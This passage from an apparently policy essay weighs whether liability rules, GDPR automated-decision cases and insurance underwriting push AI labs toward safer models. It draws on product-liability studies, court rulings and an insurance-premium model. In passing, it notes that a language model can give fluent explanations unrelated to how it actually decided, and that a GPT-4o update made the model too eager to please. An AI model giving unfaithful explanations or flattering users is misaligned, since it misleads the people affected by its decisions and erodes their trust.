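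Strict operator liability could still affect open-weight models in other ways. A bank that has the weights can retrain the model and study its internal workings more fully than a lab's ordinary customers can, or pay specialists to do so. It could also rent the model from a hosting company, which does charge a fee and might compete by offering a better-tested version. But each operator would rather have the others pay for the testing, as with the 100 customers of a paid model. Some banks would respond to the liability by going back to a paid model, hoping to find a supplier willing to share the loss.

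## What product liability has done to safety and innovation in other industries

Bertolini claims that product liability has had no measurable effect on what companies spend on safety. American studies of device makers, doctors, chemical suppliers and pilots give a more mixed picture, partly because liability can have several effects at once. A company may make its product safer, sell less of it, or drop plans for a new one. A supplier may refuse to serve a whole industry, which can keep even safe products from other companies off the market. Economists often count patents or research spending because these are easier to measure than safety, but a patent may cover a heart valve that is cheaper rather than safer.

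### Research spending

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers' research spending with their liability costs. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research intensity by 15%. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs but negative at very high ones. It was stronger for product research than for research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were worried about lawsuits over their designs.

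The data compare large American firms in the 1980s with each other, so they can't establish whether liability led firms to innovate or the reverse. Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* reports that industries with many patents tend to have high liability costs relative to sales, which may be because inventive companies attract lawsuits. Viscusi accepts that causality is hard to determine.

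Viscusi is also more pessimistic about liability than the 15% figure suggests. He cites a study in which Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found fewer non-traffic accidental deaths in states with limits on liability, such as caps on pain-and-suffering damages. They put the difference at 24,000 deaths over two decades. Viscusi concludes that less liability makes people safer, but the figure covers many kinds of accidents and doesn't show whether any manufacturer changed a design.

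If AI developers follow the same curve, most of them are probably on the rising part, because their contracts cap what customers can recover at about a year's fees. Liability for a catastrophe could move them to the falling part.

### When the user of a product is liable

American medicine offers a closer test of whether an operator's liability affects its supplier. Doctors use devices that other companies make, and an injured patient may sue the doctor for malpractice. Between 1985 and 2005, some states capped the damages patients could claim for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that inventors in states with caps filed about 14% fewer patents for medical instruments, so greater liability for the users of devices was associated with more invention.

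They explain this with a simple model in which a doctor values a device at b − rH, where b is the benefit to the patient, r is the risk of a bad outcome, and H is the doctor's likely loss from such an outcome. Even an insured doctor loses time and reputation in a dispute. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical devices.

| Device | Benefit (b) | Risk (r) | Value if H = 0.5 | Value if H = 0.1 |
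|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Safer | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Riskier but more effective | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

When liability is high, the doctor will pay up to 0.10 extra for the safer device and won't buy the riskier one. When liability is low, she won't switch to the safer device even if it costs the same, but she will pay up to 0.07 extra for the riskier one. Liability thus encourages some inventions and discourages others. The fall in patents under the caps suggests that, overall, it encouraged invention more than it discouraged it.

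Other results support this explanation. The caps had the strongest effect in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and almost no effect in dentistry. They also had no significant effect on the most and least valuable inventions, as measured by how often later patents cited them. Doctors buy breakthrough inventions whatever the liability rule is. If operators of AI systems behave similarly, holding them liable would mainly encourage modest safety improvements.

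However, Galasso and Luo found very little sign that a cap in one state reduced invention in others. It should have done so if demand from doctors were the whole explanation, because device companies can sell across the country. Much of the fall came from practising doctors in the state who were also inventors. These doctors are more like AI operators who improve their own tools, as Tsoy's operators do when they add their own safety training, than like developers responding to their customers. The study also doesn't test strict liability, because malpractice is a form of negligence.

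### When the manufacturer is sued

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, it was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device in the same category as the one in the lawsuit. Competitors also introduced fewer new devices in that category, though the drop was smaller. Other categories were unaffected, the companies filed as many patents as before, and new devices returned soon after the cases ended.

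The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. Reports of problems with them were less likely to involve deaths or injuries, and the companies filed more safety patents. Part of the improvement could have come from companies holding back their riskiest designs while they were in court, which would raise average safety without making any device safer. But the additional patents suggest that companies also worked on making their devices safer.

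The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Manufacturers delayed new products partly because a plaintiff may use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. An AI lab would find it much harder to hold back new products for that long, because it could lose its customers to newer models within months. The improvement in safety may therefore carry over to AI better than the delay in new products.

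### When suppliers leave

In the 1980s the American company Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints. Each one contained about five cents' worth of polymer from the chemical company DuPont. Surgeons found that the implants broke up and damaged bone, and Vitek, facing many lawsuits, went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had plenty of money.

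DuPont won every case that went to trial. The litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit, although it had earned only a few thousand dollars from the material in these implants. Courts already protected suppliers whose materials weren't themselves defective, but DuPont had to litigate to benefit from that protection. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced lawsuits in the same years.

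*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont then stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and that Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Implants brought in only 0.005% as much revenue as their other markets, so they had little to lose by leaving. Many of those that stayed demanded indemnities and proof that the customer could pay.

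A supplier could also raise its price to cover the risk. In Galasso and Luo's model, a supplier facing an expected liability cost of l per unit charges implant makers:

p = (1 + l)/2

No buyer would pay more than 1. Without liability, the price is 0.50 and half of the possible buyers purchase the material. If l is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter purchase it. Once l exceeds 1, no buyer would pay enough to cover the supplier's risk, so the supplier leaves this market and relies on its others.

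Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had themselves failed. After 1990, each narrow category of implant technology produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than expected, a fall of 36%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew.

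The withdrawal of suppliers is a convincing explanation for much of the decline, though probably not all of it. A loss of confidence among patients is less likely, because the number of implant operations did not fall relative to other procedures. Implant makers' fear of being sued themselves does not easily explain why American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which sold in the same market but had better access to foreign materials. Applications to the US Food and Drug Administration for high-risk implants also fell, by about half in the preferred estimate.

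In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets suppliers of implant materials get out of lawsuits early if the material wasn't defective and they took no part in designing, testing or making the implant. Patenting recovered within four or five years. The evidence that the law caused the recovery is weaker, because implant makers had also been looking for new suppliers and offering better indemnities.

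Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost at least $4.1 billion a year in lost benefits to patients, hospitals and manufacturers. They treat the figure as illustrative, and it doesn't fully account for any injuries the missing implants would have caused.

### Is a lab like DuPont?

A lab also sells one general-purpose input to many businesses, some of them start-ups that couldn't pay the damages from a serious accident. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where suppliers might leave for the same reasons. If the electrician's bank used a small software firm's loan product and that firm went bankrupt, anyone with a claim against it would then seek compensation from the lab.

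This is a problem for residual liability, Hay and Spier's remedy for insolvent buyers, because it would formally let victims sue the supplier when the buyer can't pay, as patients sued DuPont after Vitek's bankruptcy. A lab might respond by improving its model, but it could also demand proof of insurance or refuse to serve medical start-ups. Strict operator liability avoids the problem only if victims can't sue the lab as well.

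The 1998 law would be a poor basis for protecting AI labs, because it protects suppliers that stay out of their customers' work. A similar law for labs would discourage them from helping a hospital test a diagnostic tool, which is one way they could find out how their model fails.

There are also reasons to expect labs to behave differently from DuPont. The polymer was an ordinary material with many uses, and DuPont had no special knowledge of how to make a safe jaw joint from it. A lab's model, however, may itself make the decision that harms someone, and the lab can retrain the model. A lab that sells access to its model over the internet can also charge different customers different prices. Chemical companies found this difficult because buyers could get the same material second-hand or through wholesalers. A lab that stopped serving every customer making important decisions about people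 would also probably lose far more than 0.005% of its revenue.

The findings on the suppliers' own research are discouraging for alignment. Galasso and Luo found no significant rise in patents for the affected polymers. They also found no fall, even at DuPont, because the suppliers' other markets still paid for that research. DuPont responded to the lawsuits by refusing risky customers. If an AI lab did the same, that would count as conservative deployment, but its other customers would get the same model as before.

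### Old aircraft and careful pilots

By the early 1990s, American makers of small aircraft could face lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes and Piper had gone bankrupt. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used this cut-off in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* to study how owners and pilots behave when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change at that age probably comes from the people who fly it. Their sample covers 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003.

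The chance of an accident fell by about 11% when the manufacturer's liability ended. Helland and Tabarrok found almost the same result for planes that turned 18 after the law had passed, and no such fall when they reran the test as if the law had taken effect in 1987. Comparing only planes aged 17 and 19 also suggested fewer accidents, but the result was not statistically significant. The later journal article's estimate was 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

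Owners retired some of their old planes. Pilots flew much less at night, and they wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. This supports the argument that operators are more careful when they can't pass the cost of an accident to the manufacturer. These results don't show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer planes, because the study holds the design constant. Pilots also risk their own lives, whereas a bank that refuses a loan by mistake harms someone else. Ending the lab's liability to the bank might make the bank more careful, but only if the bank has to compensate the electrician.

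Liability can also make an industry less safe by keeping new products off the market. According to *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008), liability costs for small aircraft rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some people built their own planes, which crashed more often.

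AI only partly meets the conditions for this. A lab can switch off an old model it hosts, so it doesn't have to answer for thousands of 40-year-old products it no longer controls. It can't do that once it has published the model's weights. If liability made new commercial models expensive, operators might keep using old downloaded ones or adapt their own, much as pilots did with planes.

### One country's rule and a worldwide product

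Drug makers, like AI labs, sell the same product in many places with different liability rules. In *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2014) studied the effects of one American state increasing drug companies' liability. They expected the companies to change little, since one state is a small part of their market. But they thought local doctors might prescribe more, because the doctors would bear a smaller share of the liability.

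The data fit this prediction. In states where doctors and drug companies shared liability, doctors wrote 7.4% more prescriptions per visit if the law allowed higher punitive damages against the companies. In states that had capped doctors' liability, which left doctors with little to shift, they wrote 5.2% fewer. These are simple averages, but the results were similar after adjusting for other differences between states.

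Suppose a country accounts for 2% of an AI lab's sales, and its law moves $100 of expected damages per customer from operators to the lab. If the lab charges the same price everywhere, it has to raise that price by only $2. Each operator in that country is then $98 better off and may use the model for riskier decisions. The effect would disappear if the lab charged more in that country.

Strict operator liability doesn't encourage local operators in this way. Operators that account for 2% of a lab's sales have little influence over how it trains a model for the whole world, which may be a problem for Vietnam's new rule. The comparison with drugs is imperfect because American courts treat drugs as inherently risky and hold companies liable only for failing to warn of side effects, and because a lab can change its product.

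### Cars that drive themselves

Automated driving is the nearest case that involves AI. Britain has chosen a rule close to strict operator liability with recourse. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires a company to answer for how the car drives, and protects the person behind the wheel from prosecution for the car's driving.

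American courts are still working out how product liability applies to cars that partly drive themselves. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver's attention. He bent down to look for his phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

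In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement and that dozens of similar cases were under way. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

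Tesla's appeal was still pending in the summer. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), business groups argued that the verdict imposes a duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If they are right, the case counts against Weil's prediction that courts will ask only whether a company took the usual precautions.

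It is harder to show that lawsuits have changed the design of automated cars. Tesla strengthened Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars. The Benavides lawsuit was already under way, but the recall followed an investigation by the federal road-safety regulator and came well before the verdict, so it is better evidence that regulation changes design than that liability does.

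The verdict may still matter to labs whose terms tell customers to supervise their AI agents. McGee was looking for his phone when he was supposed to be watching the road, yet the jury held the manufacturer responsible for a third of the harm. If the verdict survives, a lab can't assume that assigning supervision to the operator will protect the lab when the operator predictably stops paying attention.

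## Whether responsibility for automated decisions has produced explanations or avoidance

Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has placed special duties on businesses that let software make important decisions about people. It is the longest trial so far of holding businesses responsible for the automated decisions they use. It shows what operators do when responsibility falls on them first, although it does not test strict liability, because a business that has followed the rules owes nothing for a wrong decision.

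### What the operator has to answer for

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically, as the electrician's was. Her bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, EU or national law authorizes it, or she has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on the contract or her consent, it must let her request human intervention, give her side and contest the result. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15.

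These duties fall on the bank as the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A *processor* handles data on the controller's behalf, as a lab usually does when a business customer sends it data through a paid service. The bank must choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees, but a processor is liable to victims only if it broke one of its own, narrower duties or went against the controller's instructions.

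Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company that violates people's rights up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Victims can claim compensation under Article 82 for financial and other harm if they show that the company broke the GDPR and that this harmed them. Courts presume that the company was at fault, and it escapes liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. A company that has paid full compensation can reclaim a share from any other responsible controller or processor. Vietnam's new law, by contrast, leaves such recourse to private agreements.

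Suppose the bank had a lawful basis for automating its decision about the electrician, explained the refusal properly and had an employee reconsider it, but the employee wrongly refused her again. She would still lose her €5,000 deposit, and the bank would probably owe her nothing. If the bank had ignored her request for an explanation, she could show a violation, but she would also have to show that it cost her the deposit. The bank's liability under the GDPR thus depends a lot on how it handled the decision, whereas strict liability would require only that the decision was wrong and caused harm.

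### When the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency scores people by assuming that they will behave like others with similar characteristics. When OQ asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

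The data protection commissioner in the German state of Hesse rejected a woman's complaint about her credit score in 2020. A German court then asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice considered the article's three conditions. First, there has to be a decision, which the court interpreted broadly enough to include a credit score. Second, the decision has to be based solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that the score was. Third, it has to affect the person significantly, and the German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

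SCHUFA's scoring is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates its scores. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case and whether one of the exceptions applied.

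Others have since used the ruling against credit agencies. According to PPC Land, Austria's data protection authority applied it to the agency KSV1870 and found that none of the exceptions covered its scoring. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance.

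The SCHUFA ruling is the clearest European case of responsibility moving from the business that used an automated result to the one that produced it. The change came from judges interpreting a word broadly, not from prices or contracts. But the ruling probably doesn't apply to an AI lab. SCHUFA is a controller because it holds data on people and scores them for its own business. A lab that runs a bank's applications through its model on the bank's instructions is normally a processor, and the bank remains responsible for the decision.

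The ruling also has a weakness, because SCHUFA's duties depend on how lenders behave. An agency could ask its customers to declare that they never rely mainly on the score. A regulator would then have to examine the lenders' files to check whether that was true.

### A €10 phone contract and a trade secret

The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as unable to pay. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score showing that her credit was very good.

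In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not adequately explaining CK's score. The agency provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

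The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gave CK a "genuine right to an explanation", but not necessarily to everything on the expert's list. The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. Even if its system is complicated, the agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that CK can understand which of her data it used. The judges added that it could be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result.

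The judges also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that wants to keep information secret has to give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's in each case. The judges found an Austrian law that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret incompatible with the GDPR.

Both parts of the ruling help people like the electrician, but they create less demand for interpretability than it may seem. The bank could change her irregular income to a regular one, run the model again and tell her that she would have got the loan with a regular income. It can do this without the lab's help and without knowing what happens inside the model.

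The requirement to describe what the company actually did is more demanding. A language model can write a fluent explanation for a refusal that has little to do with how it reached the decision. A bank that passed this on to the electrician would be giving her a false explanation, and it might need interpretability tools to find that out. She would have trouble noticing, and so would a regulator that didn't test the model. CK's case was easier because the agency's explanation was obviously inconsistent with the refusal, but it was still in court more than five years after she had won a final judgment. Few people will litigate that long over a €10 phone contract, so most of the pressure on companies has to come from regulators.

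### What companies had to change

In September 2025, the Hamburg data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. The company's automated system had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings, and the company had not adequately explained the refusals when the customers asked. According to the law blog datenschutz notizen, the customers received boilerplate answers. The commissioner reduced the fine because the company made considerable efforts to improve how it handled such requests, and the company accepted the penalty.

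Berlin's regulator had fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023 for a similar lack of transparency about a credit card application, according to Digital Policy Alert. Hamburg's announcement mentions improvements in how the company answers customers, but no change to the system that had refused people with good credit.

This matters for alignment, as the earlier bank example shows. The bank's wrong refusals cost applicants €1 million a year, and a better version of the model would halve that. Suppose a regulator fined the bank €500,000 for every year in which its explanations were inadequate, and no applicant sued.

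| What the bank does | Fine for poor explanations | Damages under strict operator liability |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model and its boilerplate answers | €500,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Keeps the model and explains refusals well | 0 | €1,000,000 |
| Buys the better model and keeps its boilerplate answers | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Buys the better model and explains refusals well | 0 | €500,000 |

The fine gives the bank a strong reason to write better letters but no reason to buy a better model. Strict liability gives it a strong reason to buy a better model, and a reason to write better letters only if they help some applicants get a wrong refusal overturned before they lose money. Such letters would reduce the bank's damages without changing the model.

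Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has looked more closely at the systems themselves. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian food-delivery company, €2.6 million. Foodinho had not properly told riders how its software rated them and assigned orders, and had given them no effective way to get a human to reconsider a decision, even when the software cut them off from work. The Garante ordered the company to check that its algorithms produced accurate results and to prevent discrimination through customer ratings. Foodinho challenged the fine in court. A few weeks later the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million over similar practices.

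In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million. The investigation had started after the company sent a notice deactivating the account of a rider who had died in a road accident while making a delivery. The Garante again objected to automated decisions that riders had no proper way to challenge. Its orders affected the design of the algorithms because Foodinho belonged to the group that had built them, so no cost had to pass between customer and supplier. The second fine suggests that even direct orders had not changed enough in three years.

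Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes how six Uber drivers used the GDPR to request their data and information on how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems. The drivers learned more about the algorithms, but the orders did not require Uber or Ola to change them.

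Cases like these are uncommon. In the first nine months of 2025, Hamburg's regulator closed 15 cases with fines totalling about €775,000, almost two thirds of which came from the credit card case. Most of the others concerned illegal advertising or employees looking people up in databases without a good reason. A report published by FES, a German political foundation, describes GDPR enforcement in the workplace as fragmented and too weak. A company that automates decisions can reasonably expect never to be fined for it, which reduces what it would pay a supplier to avoid a fine.

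### A human who signs

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are solely automated, so a company can try to avoid it by adding an employee to the process. Suppose a bank refuses 20,000 applications a year and employee time costs €40 an hour. Spending 30 seconds on each refusal would cost less than €7,000 a year. Spending 15 minutes, long enough to read the application and call the customer, would cost €200,000. If the law accepted either as human involvement, the bank would have an obvious reason to choose the shorter review.

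In a related case before the Amsterdam court, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases. Turki reports that, for three of the drivers, the court found Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough knowledge or authority to change the outcome.

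The reasoning in the SCHUFA case supports the same conclusion. If an employee follows the model's recommendation in almost every case, a court could treat the recommendation itself as the decision. A bank would then need to show that its employees sometimes disagree with the model and that their disagreement affects the outcome.

These rulings make token review riskier, but the people affected still have to find out about it and sue. Strict operator liability would have the same problem if it covered only automated decisions, as Vietnam's list of high-risk systems may do in practice. A legislature could avoid this by making the operator pay for a wrong decision whether or not an employee had approved it. The bank would then choose the 15-minute review only if it prevented over €193,000 more in damages a year than the quick review.

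### Fewer suppliers, and larger ones

The best measurements of how the GDPR changed companies' choice of suppliers come from websites. A website that lets an outside firm track its visitors can be responsible for what that firm does with their data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and their technology vendors, including firms that place advertisements or measure traffic. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU.

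Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly among vendors that use personal data. Google and Facebook gained relative to others. The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

Website owners were therefore willing to change suppliers when they might be held responsible for them, and pass-through requires that willingness. But the pattern doesn't show that they chose the vendors that treated data best. They may have kept the large vendors because these seemed safer to defend before a regulator or were harder to replace. An operator facing strict liability for AI decisions might similarly move to the largest lab without checking whether its model makes fewer mistakes.

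A more concentrated market could help or hurt alignment. In the earlier example with 100 operators, a developer needed at least 60 customers to recover the cost of a round of testing, so a market with fewer developers might get more testing. But large developers can also more easily impose one-sided terms on their customers. The comparison has limits, because a website can remove an advertising tool in minutes, while a bank may have built its whole lending process around one model.

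### The plan to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, says the Commission wants to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, also objects to replacing a prohibition with limited exceptions.

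One change concerns automated decisions that a company calls necessary for a contract. At present, the fact that a human could have decided equally well can count against the company. Under the proposal, that alone would not defeat the company's claim. The European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to the Uber case and concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have called automated fraud detection necessary even though employees could have done the work. Another change would let companies resist data requests made for purposes such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The institute speaks for workers, but its point about data requests is hard to dismiss, since the drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam depended on such requests.

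National governments have been less enthusiastic than the Commission about weakening Article 22. Their first compromise draft, in early 2026, dropped the proposal, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the governments agreed on a joint position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. White's summary of that position, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, lists no change to Article 22, which suggests that the proposal has stayed out.

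The European Parliament still has to agree on its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. *Ranking*, by the privacy group noyb, counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the parts on data protection and online privacy. Negotiations between the institutions will follow. Until they finish, the current Article 22 and the two court rulings continue to apply.

### Whether any of this reached the models

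The GDPR's drafters wanted privacy to influence how companies design technology, and they relied on a form of pass-through: they expected controllers to create demand for technology that protects privacy. Controllers have a legal duty to build data protection into their systems. The firms that make the technology have no such duty unless they also handle the data, and the preamble only encourages them to help their customers comply.

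SCHUFA is the best example of a redesigned model. In 2025 it announced a new credit score calculated from 12 criteria that consumers can check for themselves. A company that has to explain every score has a good reason to use a simpler one. But SCHUFA had promised more transparency before the ruling, under public criticism, so the ruling does not fully explain the change. SCHUFA also builds the model itself, so the pressure reached it directly and not through its customers.

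A simpler score isn't necessarily more accurate, and adopting one may be a way of avoiding advanced AI altogether. If the electrician's bank replaced its language model with a list of 12 criteria, it could explain its refusals much more easily, but the lab would lose a customer and learn nothing about how to improve its model. The lab would gain a reason to invest in interpretability only if the bank told it that better explanations would win back the business.

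None of these cases led a frontier lab to retrain a model so that it made fewer wrong decisions about people. The GDPR provides a basis for demanding this. Its preamble says controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, minimize the risk of errors and prevent discrimination, and the Court of Justice of the EU held in the SCHUFA case that national laws authorizing automated decisions must include these safeguards. Regulators can also demand information from processors, so they could question a lab about a model that a bank uses. A bank fined for too many wrong refusals would have a reason to ask its supplier for a better model, but regulators fined the companies in Berlin and Hamburg for explaining their refusals badly.

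## Whether insurers reward safer AI or refuse to cover it

A business that had to pay for every mistake its AI system made would probably buy insurance. The insurer would then bear much of the cost of a bad model, and it could identify bad models sooner than any single operator because it handles claims from many customers. Whether it charges less for a safer model depends on *underwriting*, the process of assessing a risk and deciding whether to cover it, on what terms and at what price.

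### From the bank's premium to the lab

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for insuring AI agents. Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells this kind of insurance. The other contributors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and insurers.

Under the plan, the insurer first asks the bank what its system does, including whether it recommends refusals or issues them, and whether the person overseeing it understands its safeguards. The insurer then has the system tested. Performance evaluations measure how often it fails in ordinary use, and *red teaming*, a deliberate attempt to break it, shows how much damage a failure could do. The results stand in for the long claims records that insurers have for cars and houses. In simplified form, the premium is:

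(severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of one failure, probability is the chance of a failure each time the bank uses the system, and exposure is how often the bank uses it. The adjustments reflect the system's design and safeguards, the customer's industry, and the risk that many customers will suffer losses at once.

For the electrician's bank, a wrong refusal costs €5,000. The model processes 100,000 applications a year, each with a 0.2% chance of being wrongly refused, so the expected damages are €1 million a year. With a 20% margin and no adjustments, the annual premium is €1.25 million. The better-tested version of the model would halve the errors and cost the bank an extra €300,000 a year.

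| How the insurer sets the premium | Premium with the present model | Premium with the better version | Bank's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the bank's revenue and industry | €1,250,000 | €1,250,000 | 0 |
| The same, with a 25% discount for good safeguards | €1,250,000 | €937,500 | €312,500 |
| By the error rate in tests | €1,250,000 | €625,000 | €625,000 |

If the premium depends only on revenue and industry, the bank keeps its present model. It would switch only for a discount of more than 24%. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security, so a discount at the top of that range would barely be enough.

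Insurers can also reward safer AI through the terms of the policy. If the bank had to pay the first €1,000 of each claim itself, the better version would save it €100,000 a year even at a fixed premium. The insurer could also refuse to pay claims if the bank had stopped testing its system, or raise the premium after a bad year. An insurer can judge a bank's risk well from past claims if there are 200 a year, but it can learn very little from the claims history of an operator that expects one loss in 50 years.

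### One fault, a thousand claims

Insurance works because customers rarely all have losses in the same year. AI makes simultaneous losses more likely, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because many users found the model too eager to please. Every business using that version received the same flaw at the same time.

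Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators that use the same model, each with a 2% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $20 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than $40 million in a year. But if they all come from a single fault in the model, it will pay $1 billion about one year in 50 and nothing in the others.

The insurer has to keep enough money to cover the bad year, and its investors want a return on that money. If they want 10% a year, each operator's premium has to be about $22,000 when losses are independent and $118,000 when they occur together, before other costs and profit. Few operators would pay $118,000 to insure against an expected loss of $20,000.

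Real portfolios fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues point out that labs offer several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and that most software firms keep a backup from another lab. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but not when the model is wrongly rejecting loan applicants and nobody has noticed.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurers normally pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, which insure insurers, but a reinsurer gains little by pooling customers who all depend on the same model.

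Insurers usually protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding some shared failures. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, at least for now. This makes sense for an insurer, but it means the policy doesn't cover the losses that only the developer can prevent. The bank's premium would then depend on its own settings and procedures, and would not fall if the lab improved the model.

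The exclusion is also hard to apply. To find out why the electrician's application failed, the insurer might have to run it again on the bare model, without the bank's instructions and data. If the bank had not kept adequate records, the insurer and the bank could argue for years about whose mistake it was.

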